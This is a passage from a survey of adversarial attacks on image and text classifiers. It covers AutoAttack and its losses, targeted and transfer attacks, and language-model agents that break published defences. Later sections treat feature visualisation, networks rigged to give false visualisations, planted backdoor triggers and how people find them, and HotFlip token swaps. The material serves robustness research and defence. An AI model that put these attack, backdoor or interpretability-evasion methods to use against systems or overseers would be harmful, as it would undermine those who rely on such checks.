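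Each of these indicates that the attack is working badly. For example, an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace it entirely, so the success rate should reach 100%. The list may not cover every case. Researchers working on text have also concluded that a model was robust when the attack was just weak.

Defences of this kind still appear. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the training program draws a label at random, usually according to the network's probabilities, and makes that label more likely if it is correct. A six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 5% for the same design with ordinary training. Its gradients were smaller and kept changing direction, which made them less useful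 to PGD. But adversarial examples built on ordinarily trained networks still transferred to it, and Zou and colleagues concluded that the vulnerable regions remained. Combining the method with adversarial training gave 36.27% accuracy under a stronger version of PGD, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. The combination also did better against transferred attacks and attacks that only query the model, so masking probably does not explain the whole gain.

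### An attack with nothing to tune

Overcoming gradient masking took expert work on each defence. Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, so that anyone could test a new defence without adjusting the attack. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might find errors that AutoAttack missed.

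PGD moves by the same amount at every step, and the result depends heavily on the amount chosen. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and carries over a quarter of the previous movement into each new step. At scheduled checks, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. In a 100-step attack, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search is broad at first and increasingly local.

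They also replaced the loss. Cross-entropy fails when logits are very large, as they are after defensive distillation, and a network's logits can be multiplied by 100 without changing a single label. Carlini and Wagner's logit margin avoids the softmax, but it too grows with the logits. Croce and Hein divided the margin by another difference between logits. If y is the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

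−(z_y − largest logit of any other class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

and the attacker tries to raise it above zero. For a cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, the loss is −2/3. With logits of 400, 200 and 100 it is still −2/3.

The choice of loss affected the strength of the attack more than the step size did. Across 43 defended models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss reduced it only to 54.00%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%. The logit margin loss did nearly as well on average, at 49.46%, but failed more badly on individual models.

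### Nine targets instead of none

AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, but it also runs targeted attacks. An untargeted attack with the DLR loss pushes towards the wrong class with the highest current logit, even when another class would be easier to reach.

Suppose the network in the cat example is roughly linear within the budget. Using the whole budget to favour dog raises the dog logit by 1.25 relative to cat's, which is not enough to close the gap of 2. Using it to favour truck would raise the truck logit by 3.8 relative to cat's, enough to close the gap of 3, because the truck logit responds more strongly to pixel changes. If the changes that favour dog do little for truck, the untargeted attack never switches to truck, and the picture wrongly counts as robust even though an attack targeting truck succeeds.

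The targeted DLR loss for a target t is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator had to change because the old one fails when the target class ranks third. With the old denominator, an attack targeting truck would start with a loss of −(4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1. The loss would stay at −1 as long as cat ranked first and truck third, so the attacker would have no gradient to follow.

The full ensemble consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

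1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient.

The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. Square Attack is included partly because gradient masking cannot stop an attack that never uses the gradient. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For nearly all of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

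### Better targets and smaller changes

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, so the choice of targets matters there. AutoAttack takes the wrong classes with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) instead divides each class's gap to the correct class by the size of that gap's gradient, which estimates how far the attacker would have to move the image to close the gap. In the cat example, dog is 1.6 budgets away and truck is 0.8, so MALT ranks truck first despite its lower logit. DeepFool used the same estimate in 2015 to find the nearest wrong label. MALT uses it only to pick the targets, then runs Auto-PGD on them.

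On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on others that AutoAttack had counted as robust, and it ran five times faster. MALT's underlying attack was not new, so the additional successes show that some images had seemed robust only because earlier attacks had not targeted the right class.

MALT helps an attacker who will accept any error. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, addressed the case where the target is fixed and the attacker wants the smallest change that reaches it. Most targeted attacks simply raise the target's probability, without considering how much the pixels must change to move the network's outputs in that direction. Close to a given image, a network behaves roughly like a matrix J of derivatives, with one row for each output. The smallest pixel change that shifts the outputs by a vector d then has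 a squared length of

dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

JMA looks for the shift d that puts the target first with the smallest change to the image. For the linear approximation, this solves exactly the problem Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013. Real networks are not linear, so the change it finds is only near-minimal, and the attack may have to repeat the calculation, though it needs very few steps. JMA also works on classifiers that give an image several labels at once, where it could change up to half of the labels to ones chosen in advance.

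### Rounding error in the cross-entropy gradient

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explained why cross-entropy misleads attackers even when the gradient does not vanish altogether. In an untargeted attack, the gradient is a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by its probability. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, every term is tiny. Rounding error in the common 32-bit number format can be as large as 2⁻²³, or about one part in eight million, so a term close to that size may consist largely of error.

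To fix this, Yu and colleagues multiply every logit by t/Δ before computing the loss, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits. With t = 1, logits of 400, 200 and 100 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, which are large enough to give a usable gradient. A larger t magnifies the gradient but also pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which shrinks it. With two classes, the best t is about 1.28. Yu and colleagues recompute the best t at every step. An earlier version of the method, from 2023, fixed t at 1, which was already close to the best value, so the new version gained little.

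Each loss was tested with 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and the results were compared with those of AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps. The robust accuracies below are for three of the defences, in this order: a 2019 method called neural level sets, a large adversarially trained network from 2020, and a form of adversarial training designed to increase the distance to the nearest wrong label.

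| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Large adversarially trained network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Nearly half of the robustness that neural level sets showed against plain cross-entropy attacks came from the choice of loss, which made them look like the best of the three defences. Croce and Hein had already found that almost every entry of this network's gradient was zero and that dividing its logits by a constant made the attack work again. Using the logit margin loss from 2016 works equally well. On most adversarially trained networks, rescaling lowers robust accuracy by one to three points, and a single rescaled attack comes close to AutoAttack's result with a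 small fraction of the compute. MMA training is an exception, because AutoAttack found errors in that network that none of the single attacks found.

Rounding may not account for the whole improvement, because rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class, and therefore the attack's direction. The analysis also covers targeted attacks and recommends using a larger t until they succeed, but all the experiments used untargeted attacks.

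### The most robust classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It restricts which kinds of models qualify so that a standard attack gives reliable results, and it also accepts attacks designed for a specific defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model in each category. The fourth column gives the share of initially correct answers that AutoAttack turns into errors.

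| Test | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost | Best ordinary classifier, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 20% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% | 91.00% |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024. Rankings differ a little between papers. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the CIFAR-10 network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* first.

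The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from about 46% in 2017 to 75%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because some attacked images no longer clearly show the object named in their label.

These figures mean that an attacker with white-box access who will accept any wrong class fails on about four out of five images that the best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models classify correctly. A targeted attack cannot succeed more often on the same images. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes, and an image that can be pushed into one of them often can't be pushed into the other eight, so the success rate for a single chosen class is presumably well below 20%.

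The figures hold only for the stated budgets, and a somewhat larger change, or one of a different kind, will fool the classifier on more images. Many classifiers also have no such defence, perhaps partly because it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate on these than the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design, but when Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was still 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10.

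### The attacked model and other models

A targeted attack that works nearly every time on one network may hardly ever work on another. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, measured both success rates on generated images. They used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot, and tried to get each subject classified as each of 30 ImageNet classes. They used the gradient of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, to steer the last 15 of the generator's 50 steps. They set no perturbation budget, so any part of the picture could change. They then tested the finished pictures, unchanged, on five other classifiers.

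The baseline attack made ResNet-50 give the target label for 93.33% of the 600 combinations of subject and target. On the other five classifiers, the success rate averaged 0.20%, and the target was among the five most probable classes an average of 2.17% of the time.

The three new methods add a second object to the background, called a carrier, so that the attack can change the carrier more and the subject less. Two of them reached 95.00% to 99.67% on ResNet-50. The third, which applies the attack while the generator is still generating the background, reached only 27.83% to 74.17%.

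Transfer to the five other classifiers depended mainly on the carrier. When the carrier merely resembled the target, as a minivan resembles an ambulance, these classifiers ranked the target among their top five for 3.00% to 7.23% of pictures. When the carrier was an actual example of the target class, such as a school bus in the background, they did so for 34.23% to 55.07% of pictures, with an average of 47%. Most of this apparent transfer came from putting the target in the picture, since the classifiers already ranked it among their top five for about 36% of these pictures before the attack. People still regarded the original subject as the main content in 5,398 of 5,400 attacked pictures.

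Untargeted attacks transfer between networks more easily than targeted ones because the second network can make any mistake, not necessarily the same one as the first. Carlini and Wagner got targeted examples to transfer by making the first network very confident in the target, but their networks were small and had ten classes. A high white-box success rate is therefore weak evidence of the risk to a classifier whose weights are secret.

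### Agents that attack published defences

Even with AutoAttack available, unusual defences still need a custom attack, and someone has to read the code to find the part that interferes with the gradient. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents based on language models could do this work, using both simplified image defences written as exercises and the original code of defences from research papers. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences. Another, built on a stronger language model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences.

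The researchers attribute the gap to the difference between exercise code and real research code. The ranking of the two agents also reversed between the two sets, so success on tidy exercises poorly predicted success on real defences. Language models have improved much since early 2025, so these rates are probably too low for current agents. Even a low rate is useful to someone testing defences because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a single working attack refutes a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

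## Constructed images as explanations of classifiers, 2015 to 2023

If a targeted attack starts from random noise and has no perturbation budget, the resulting image should show what the network responds to when it scores the chosen class. Researchers have used constructed images to study networks since 2009, and from 2015 they found ways to make them recognisable. They still disagree about how much these images explain. People often learn more about a neuron from ordinary photographs, but constructed images can reveal features that no available photograph contains.

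### The search and its noise

Feature visualisation replaces the attacker's loss with an activation h(x), the strength of a chosen neuron's response to the image x, and climbs it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · ∇ₓ h(xₖ)

The choice of h depends on the question. A researcher can maximise one neuron at one position, the average over a channel, or the logit of a whole class. In the networks that most of this work studies, a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same detector at every position in the image. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses channels.

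To construct an image for a class, the article recommends maximising the class's logit rather than its probability. In the cat example, lowering the cat and dog logits to −2 raises the probability of truck from about 4% to 91% without adding any evidence of a truck. The article gives this as the standard explanation for why maximising probabilities produces poorer images, but it also suggests that softmax may be harder to optimise through.

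Without further constraints, the search fills the image with fine, meaningless texture that activates the neuron strongly. If it runs long enough, some of what the neuron actually detects also appears, but the texture dominates. The article describes these patterns as closely related to adversarial examples. They seem to arise partly because layers that shrink the image, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A step that is steepest under the L-infinity norm, like that of the fast gradient sign method, also produces more fine texture than an ordinary gradient step.

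Researchers have three main ways to suppress the texture:

- They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This removes noise but also weakens genuine edges.
- They shift, scale and rotate the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern has to activate the neuron in many positions. The article's own recipe uses shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes in scale of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, over 2,560 steps.
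- They search through the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. This gives the most photographic results, but it can be unclear which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

The article also adjusts the strengths of waves of different widths rather than individual pixels, scaling them so that fine waves don't dominate, and separates colours that tend to vary together. In principle, this change of coordinates leaves the best possible images unchanged, but it affects which of the many good ones the search reaches.

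These methods differ in how tightly they constrain the search for an image. An unconstrained search produces an adversarial example, while the most constrained can only pick photographs from a dataset. Looser constraints help researchers avoid being misled by objects that merely appear together in photographs, but the resulting images are less relevant to the network's ordinary use.

A single image can also mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a neuron. One visualisation in the article showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers optimised several images at once, with a term that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset that activated the neuron broadly supported this, including one of a spoon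 with a similar texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single neurons are not always the right thing to visualise.

### Patterns that survive a change of view

Attackers used random transformations for a different reason. Many early adversarial examples stopped working when the camera angle or lighting changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimised for all the expected views at once. If t is a random transformation, their attack maximises

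average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where d is the visible difference between the altered and original images after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises that difference. At each step, the attack samples new transformations and averages their gradients, as later attacks did against randomised defences.

For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t is a rendering program that draws the object from a random angle. Once the angle and lighting are fixed, every pixel in the drawing is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues made surfaces for ten digital objects, with 20 random target labels for each. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of new views. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times.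 The network labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. Wider ranges of transformations generally required larger changes to the surface.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to hide the change. They optimised a patch p that replaces part of the picture:

maximise over p: average over x, t, l of [ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

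Here x is a random photograph, l is a location, t is a transformation of the patch, and A pastes the patch into the photograph. Because the average covers many photographs, the patch has to work in almost any scene. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

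The sticker's bright, swirling pattern looks a little like a shiny toaster. At the same size, such patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because training photographs may contain several objects but have only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient object. A patch can be more salient than anything in a real scene. A patch therefore reveals something about the network in general, whereas an ordinary adversarial example may depend on the details of one photograph.

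### Images from adversarially trained classifiers

Instead of constraining the image, a researcher can change the classifier. An attacker generally needs a larger and more visible change to fool an adversarially trained network. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate pictures with an ordinary targeted attack. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of each class's photographs, drew a blurry starting image x₀ from it, and used projected gradient descent to solve

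minimise loss(x′, y) such that ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

where y is the class they wanted. The results were recognisable animals and objects, with no image generator or penalty on noise. The same attack turned horses into zebras and sketches into realistic pictures. Maximising a single activation inside the network added a particular feature, such as grass or sky, to a selected part of a photograph.

The ImageNet pictures scored better than those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one standard measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, was 259 for these pictures and 233 for BigGAN. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 36.0 for these pictures and 7.4 for BigGAN, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures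 are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to other classifiers and so inflate the confidence of the one used to compute the Inception Score.

The pictures also exposed faults in what a classifier had learned. One network trained to separate horses from zebras apparently relied on the background, and attacks on it did not meaningfully change the animals. But images from an adversarially trained network explain only that network, and a researcher may have wanted to understand an ordinary one. The ImageNet classifier here was only 45% accurate. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), which uses adversarially trained classifiers to steer an image generator, notes that the same optimisation on an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible and meaningless changes.

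### What people learn from the images

An image can look meaningful without helping anyone predict the network's behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of Inception v1. Each participant saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activated a channel. As a guide, they had nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either visualisations made with the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet.

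People chose correctly 82% of the time with constructed images and 92% with photographs, while guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for constructed images and 91% for photographs. People also did better with a single strongly activating photograph (73%) than with a single constructed image (about 65%). Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that the 2017 article had picked out as especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones.

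One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the images people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant for a network's behaviour on natural images. This is reasonable for everyday use, but it leaves out inputs unlike anything in the dataset, where constructed images would be most useful. The test was also easy in one respect, because one photograph activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly.

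Much the same group then designed the test with covered patches in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. It should have suited constructed images better, because optimisation is supposed to separate causes from correlates, but they again had no clear advantage over photographs. The researchers also tried blurring everything in the example photographs except the most important patch, and showing photographs and constructed images together, but neither helped noticeably more. The two lead researchers did about as well as the 323 online participants. People also beat chance without any examples, so part of every score came from guessing which part of the photograph looked important.

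Both experiments used Inception v1, a network from 2014, and larger networks might have clearer units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared models of different sizes, designs and training methods and found that none of these differences made individual units easier for people to interpret. The comparison assumed that each feature corresponds to one unit. If networks spread features over many units, images of single units may be unhelpful even if the search works well.

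### Networks that produce false visualisations

The human studies used networks that nobody had tampered with. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Their first method exploits the fact that a visualisation starts from noise and never looks like a photograph during the search. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation in progress, which it did correctly 99.49% of the time. They then combined it with two existing units, F for feathers and D for donuts:

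B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 1,000 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 8 and D = 1. E is 1 for the photograph, so B is 0, C is 8 and A responds like the feather unit. During visualisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A responds like the donut unit. The search therefore follows only the donut unit's gradient and produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception v1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, the visualisations showed the Mona Lisa.

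Their second method needs no extra classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest value produced by any photograph. Above that level, the new units control the search. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

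Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers need to worry about someone sabotaging their network in this way. Their experiments mainly show that a unit's visualisation can be independent of its behaviour on photographs. They then looked for a similar mismatch in unmodified networks by comparing the activations for visualisations and photographs layer by layer. If a visualisation of a cat unit shows what matters in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs do. The network processed the visualisations very differently, and they concluded that visualisations do not explain how it handles natural images. They also proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

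A visualisation can be correct even though the network processes it differently from natural images. An image of nothing but fur might activate many units differently from a photograph of a dog and still correctly show that one unit responds to fur. To check a visualisation, a researcher has to use it to predict how the network will respond to natural images, then test the prediction.

### From a bee to a fly

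Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, built such a test into their method. They wanted attacks that a person could describe in words. Adversarial patches made pixel by pixel tend to contain fine texture and no coherent objects, so they used BigGAN to draw the patches. The attack changes BigGAN's latent representation, the numbers that its inner layers pass on as it draws, and backpropagation carries the classifier's gradient through the finished picture to those numbers. If δ is the change to the latent representation, the attack solves

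minimise over δ: average over x, t, l of [ loss(A(x, δ, t, l), target) + regularisation ]

As in *Adversarial Patch*, the average covers photographs, transformations and locations. The regularisation always includes a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. It can also include three terms that disguise the patch by making it look realistic, clearly resemble some class, and not resemble the target. The disguise helps the researcher, who would learn little about what else the network mistakes for a fly from a patch that looks like a fly.

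The attacks worked well against a ResNet-50, using patches that covered a sixteenth of the picture. Casper and colleagues compared seven versions, and the pixel-level patches of 2017 were the least effective. Pasting in a shrunken photograph of the target class gave the target an average probability of only 0.24%. They also printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects. In these photographs the target's average probability was 31%, but it varied widely.

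To explain the network, they proceeded in four steps:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly, and optimise patches that make pictures of bees look like flies to the network.
2. Look through the patches for anything that resembles a real object. Several of these had coloured circles.
3. Form a hypothesis, in this case that a bee with colourful balls counts as a fly.
4. Paste a photograph of a suitable object into photographs of bees, and see whether the label changes.

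Pasting a traffic light into one picture changed the network's answer from a bee, with 55% confidence, to a fly, with 97% confidence. Since the traffic light came from an ordinary photograph, a hidden pattern in the optimised patch could not have caused the change. Blue objects also made the network classify Indian elephants as African ones.

Feature visualisation was less useful here. When the researchers made images that maximised the fly logit, they found little that resembled a traffic light, and their images for African elephants contained no more blue than those for Indian elephants. Feature visualisation shows what is typical of a class, whereas a patch trained on pictures of bees shows what changes the classifier's output from bee to fly, which can be quite different when the classes already share most of their features.

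The evidence came from a few hand-picked cases. Casper and colleagues tried the procedure on four pairs of classes, usually testing ten natural objects for each, and showed the six of 50 photographs in which the target's probability rose most. Their attempt to turn traffic lights into flies failed. They described the evaluation as a proof of concept.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the search for natural objects. Their program, SNAFUE, makes ten synthetic patches and compares them with 265,457 natural image patches, using activations near the end of the network. It discards natural patches for which the target class is already among the classifier's top ten guesses, tests the 300 closest remaining ones on photographs of the source class, and keeps the best ten. The program found natural patches that worked for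 each of the nine earlier examples of this kind of attack on ImageNet classifiers.

In a broader test, the researchers paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches the program chose, 6.9% changed the label to the target on at least half of the source photographs, after subtracting cases where the network gave that label without the patch. Patches cut from photographs of the target class did so 10.4% of the time. Some successes pointed to biases in the training data. For example, adding young children to a photograph of a tandem bicycle made the network label it a tricycle. Unrelated classes were much harder to confuse. When the researchers tried to change labels from clothing to traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

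### Finding a planted trigger

Examples like the traffic light show that constructed images can help, but not how often. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's faults, so nobody can count the ones a method misses. The 2023 paper therefore planted faults and asked people to find them. This also tests constructed images on features a researcher doesn't know to look for, where dataset photographs are least useful.

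Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes over ImageNet with some images and labels altered. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label. Four were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jaguar fur. The other four were natural objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

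The researchers then ran seven existing methods and two new ones on each wrong label. The methods received the label but no examples of the trigger. Each made 100 images. People saw the ten with the best loss and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine.

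In the table below, the average for each kind of trigger covers only four triggers. TABOR is a method for recovering planted triggers. "Fourier" visualisations are made by adjusting waves, as in the 2017 article, and "network-drawn" ones by adjusting the weights of a small network that draws the image.

| Method | All 12 | Pasted pictures | Styles | Natural objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 18% | 20% | 27% | 9% |
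| Fourier visualisation, inner neurons | 12% | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| Fourier visualisation, class logit | 12% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Network-drawn visualisation, inner neurons | 24% | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| Network-drawn visualisation, class logit | 37% | 62% | 6% | 45% |
| Adversarial patch | 30% | 48% | 18% | 25% |
| Feature-level adversary, 2021 method | 47% | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator (new) | 42% | 42% | 13% | 71% |
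| SNAFUE (new) | 39% | 29% | 10% | 77% |
| All nine together | 49% | 58% | 8% | 81% |

Methods that used an image generator did best on natural objects, presumably because a generator trained on photographs can produce a sandwich more easily than a smiley face. None of the methods reliably revealed styles. The standard Fourier visualisations, which most of the human studies had used, did no better than guessing. But this wasn't true of all feature visualisation, since the network-drawn version scored 37% when it maximised the class logit.

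Results varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With images from the retrained generator, 100% of people identified the sandwich and 1% the fork, while with the adversarial patch, 90% identified the fork and 3% the sandwich. A score near zero is worse than guessing, so those images pointed people towards a wrong answer. A researcher who didn't know the true trigger could not tell from the images alone whether they were informative or misleading. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods together, although people who saw all the images did not do significantly better than people who saw only those from the best single method.

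They also tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of a given image that matter most to the network's output. These methods had an easier task, because each was given an image that already contained the trigger and only had to highlight it. The researchers measured how well each map matched the trigger's true position, and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it modestly on average. The paper concludes that constructed images achieve more with less information. This comparison is indirect, because the constructed images were scored by a survey and the attribution maps by a correlation.

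Real faults are probably harder to find than these triggers, because deliberate training creates an unusually strong link between a trigger and its label. The researchers also already knew which label was wrong, and a person investigating an unfamiliar fault has no list of eight answers to choose from. Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models, where a planted trigger may be a short phrase and they have to search over whole words.

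## Attacks on text classifiers, 2016 to 2022

Researchers who adapted image attacks to text mostly tested them on small classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or sort news stories by topic. By 2022 the best attacks fooled such classifiers on more than 90% of short reviews. Few of these attacks show how hard it is to produce a chosen label, because any wrong label counted as a success or the task had only two labels. The attacks also changed the meaning of many texts.

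### Steps that stop between words

The most direct translation of an image attack moves each word's embedding a little in the direction that raises the loss. The result matches no word, but adversarial training doesn't need real text. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, tried to make such changes readable. Their method, sparse projected gradient descent, treats a review as follows:

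1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every word's embedding, and take a step of fixed length that raises the loss.
2. Replace each step with its component towards a single neighbouring word, picked from the 15 nearest because its direction fits the step best.
3. Cancel all but the largest steps. In the best version, 75% of the words stayed as they were.

A researcher can read the result as a short list of words, each shifted towards one other word. The altered reviews were also more natural than those from two earlier methods, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the text a lower probability. Average perplexity was 117.9 for the original reviews, 119.0 for the altered ones, and 122.5 and 123.9 for the earlier methods. Adversarial training with the new method gave 93.5% accuracy, about the same as with the earlier methods and slightly above the 92.7% without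 adversarial training.

The method altered word vectors without replacing any words. Each altered vector usually still lay closer to its original word than to any other, so rounding it to the nearest word would mostly undo the attack.

### Ranking every swap from one gradient

An attacker who needs real text has to swap whole tokens. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues replaced words with nearby ones until the label changed. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once.

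Suppose token a stands at some position. In the one-hot vector, swapping it for token b subtracts 1 in place a and adds 1 in place b. If the loss were linear, it would change by the derivative for entry b minus the derivative for entry a. Because the embedding is the one-hot vector times the embedding matrix, each of those derivatives is the dot product of a token's embedding e with g, the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) This gives the first-order estimate:

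estimated change in loss = (e_b − e_a) · g

Suppose a sentiment classifier uses the four-word vocabulary from the first section, and its input is "good movie". The attacker wants the label "negative", so they try to lower the loss for that label. Suppose the gradient of that loss at the position of "good" is (0.5, 2.0).

| Word in that position | Embedding | e · g | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
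| good (current) | (0.1, 0.7) | 1.45 | 0 |
| movie | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| film | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.65 | −0.80 |
| dull | (0.2, −0.6) | −1.10 | −2.55 |

One backward pass gives g for every position in the text. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is enough to rank about 600,000 swaps, whereas computing their exact effects would take about 600,000 forward passes.

The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the slope at "good" stays the same all the way to "dull". If the loss started at 2, the estimate after the swap would be −0.55, but cross-entropy is never negative. The example is also flawed because a review that says "dull movie" really is negative, so classifying it as negative would be correct.

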